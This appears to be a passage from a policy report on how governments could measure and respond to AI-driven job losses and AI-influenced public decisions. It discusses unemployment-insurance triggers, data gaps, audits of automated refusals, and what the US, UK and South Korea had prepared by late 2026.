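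Whether a trigger is met can depend on the choice of data. A law might, for example, start payments once young workers in exposed occupations fall 10 points behind other young workers. By 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll records, which would have started the payments, but 2 points in the government's household survey, which would not have.

A trigger can also switch off too soon. The existing federal extended-benefits scheme starts when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming regular unemployment benefits. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, found that this count leaves out people who have moved on to an extension. In Minnesota the official rate fell to 4.80% in late 2020, which ended extended benefits for about 25,000 people. With everyone on an extension included, the rate was 7.41% and rising. The same flaw ended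 the scheme early in 33 states and territories.

The rule also requires the claims rate to be at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years, which would be a problem if AI reduced employment permanently. Suppose the rate rises from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. By the third year the previous average is also 5.5%, so the extension ends although no jobs have come back, unless the state has adopted an optional trigger that still applies. Under Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*, benefits would instead shrink only once unemployment had fallen and the share of prime-age adults with a job had risen. Using unemployment rather than claims would also help because, as Equitable Growth reports, claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026.

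Employers could manipulate some indicators. Andy Challenger, who tracks layoff announcements, said in Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* that businesses had avoided blaming AI for fear of a public backlash. He thought this might be changing as executives tried to justify their AI spending to shareholders. Job counts by occupation are less vulnerable to this, though employers could still change their clerks' job titles. Payroll tax records are harder to fake, but in most American states they do not include workers' occupations. Politicians may interfere too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

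### What governments would have to measure

Governments have much better data on jobs than on delegated decisions.

| | Partly in place | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Employment by occupation and age, hiring, unemployment, firms' use of AI | Jobs that employers never create, freelancers' pay, tasks that firms have handed to AI |
| Delegated decisions | Public lists of some systems, appeal results for some benefits | Decisions that AI makes or shapes, how often officials override it, errors among people who never appeal, staff who could work without it |

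Several groups are trying to improve the data on jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab is building a system to track exposed occupations continuously instead of through occasional studies. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks people use Claude for, and wants AI companies to be required to report such data. It also proposes a small government unit to watch for early signs of disruption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already promised a research hub on AI and work in the Department of Labor.

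Comparable efforts on delegation are hard to find. Benefit tribunals often publish how many appeals succeed, but they seldom separate out the decisions that software influenced. Few agencies publish how often their officials override AI, and that figure would be ambiguous on its own. If officials override 2% of recommendations, they may be catching every mistake made by a system that is wrong 2% of the time, or only a fifth of the mistakes made by one that is wrong 10% of the time. An agency can tell the difference only by having people recheck a random sample of cases.

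Those checks could have a trigger of their own. Suppose an agency rechecks 400 refusals every three months and must stop automating refusals if more than 20 of them, or 5%, are wrong. Even if the true error rate is an acceptable 4%, about one in eight quarterly checks will exceed that limit by chance. Checking 1,600 refusals against the same 5% limit cuts that to about one in fifty. But stopping the software helps only if enough caseworkers remain to take over, so the law would have to protect their jobs as well.

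### Planning in stages or for any shock

AI Frontiers argues in its roadmap that people who expect ordinary technological change and people who expect mass job loss may be describing different stages of one transition. In the near term, some occupations shrink but other jobs exist, so governments should improve job support, labour data and payment systems. In the medium term, AI takes over whole workflows and tax revenue from wages weakens, so governments would reform taxes and subsidise work such as elderly care. In the long term, machines do most valuable work, and people may need shares in AI companies and free basic services.

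The stages are useful because tools built for one can serve the next. A payment system that a government builds for unemployment benefits could later send everyone a dividend. But the roadmap gives no threshold for moving between stages, and its order is misleading about when to broaden ownership of capital. AI Frontiers itself cites economists who want to start now because the process would take decades. The roadmap covers only work and income, so it doesn't help a government decide when to stop cutting caseworkers.

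Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's approach depends less on predicting what comes next. They want institutions to reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Kapoor and Narayanan, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Its main example is computer security, which improved without restrictions on access to computers because companies fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them.

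That essay is about the misuse of AI, but the idea also applies to job loss and delegated decisions. Unemployment insurance helps people no matter why they lost their jobs, and an agency that can run without its software can survive a fault, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. Resilience helps less against permanent change, because benefits run out if people can't find new jobs, and spare caseworkers can't help much if they have forgotten how to decide cases.

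### What governments had prepared by December 2026

The US federal government had done little to prepare for job losses from AI. Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reported that economists agreed the safety net was not ready for widespread displacement. In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to fight fraud in unemployment insurance and make payments faster and fairer. But according to NELP, Congress halved the funding for this work in 2023, and the Trump administration later took back money that states had already received.

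The federal government has started one long-term measure, a $1,000 investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, but the oldest of these children will not turn 18 until 2043. States have concentrated on notice and disclosure. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) describes a New Jersey bill that would require 90 days' notice when more than 25 employees lose their jobs to AI. This bill and similar ones in California, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota were still proposals as of August.

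The United Kingdom has put more effort into training and monitoring. In January 2026 the government announced a unit to study AI's effects on work and set a target of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. Its unemployment insurance benefit remains small, at less than £100 a week for up to six months, regardless of former pay. Government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use in important decisions, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 had appeared by January 2025.

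South Korea's broad AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires human oversight of "high-impact" systems, including those used in hiring and lending, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea has also created jobs on a large scale, through a public programme that provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021, according to AI Frontiers. The programme was created to address poverty in old age rather than AI, and many of its jobs are part-time and poorly paid, so they would not replace a professional's salary.

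### Why politicians hold back

Politicians find it hard to act on job losses whose cause is disputed, especially when employers have reasons both to hide AI's role and to exaggerate it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, which makes restrictions more tempting even where resilience would work better.

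Political spending is another obstacle. Axios reports that political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily to defeat Bores. They may not have been objecting to his dividend in particular, since he had also co-written New York's AI safety law. Still, other candidates can see that proposing rules for AI can draw well-funded opposition.

Elections add to the problem because members of the US House of Representatives face voters every two years, while a better benefits system may prove its worth only in the next crisis. Automatic triggers make the vote easier, since lawmakers can promise help now and leave the cost to whoever is in office when the help starts. But those successors can repeal the promise before they have to pay for it.
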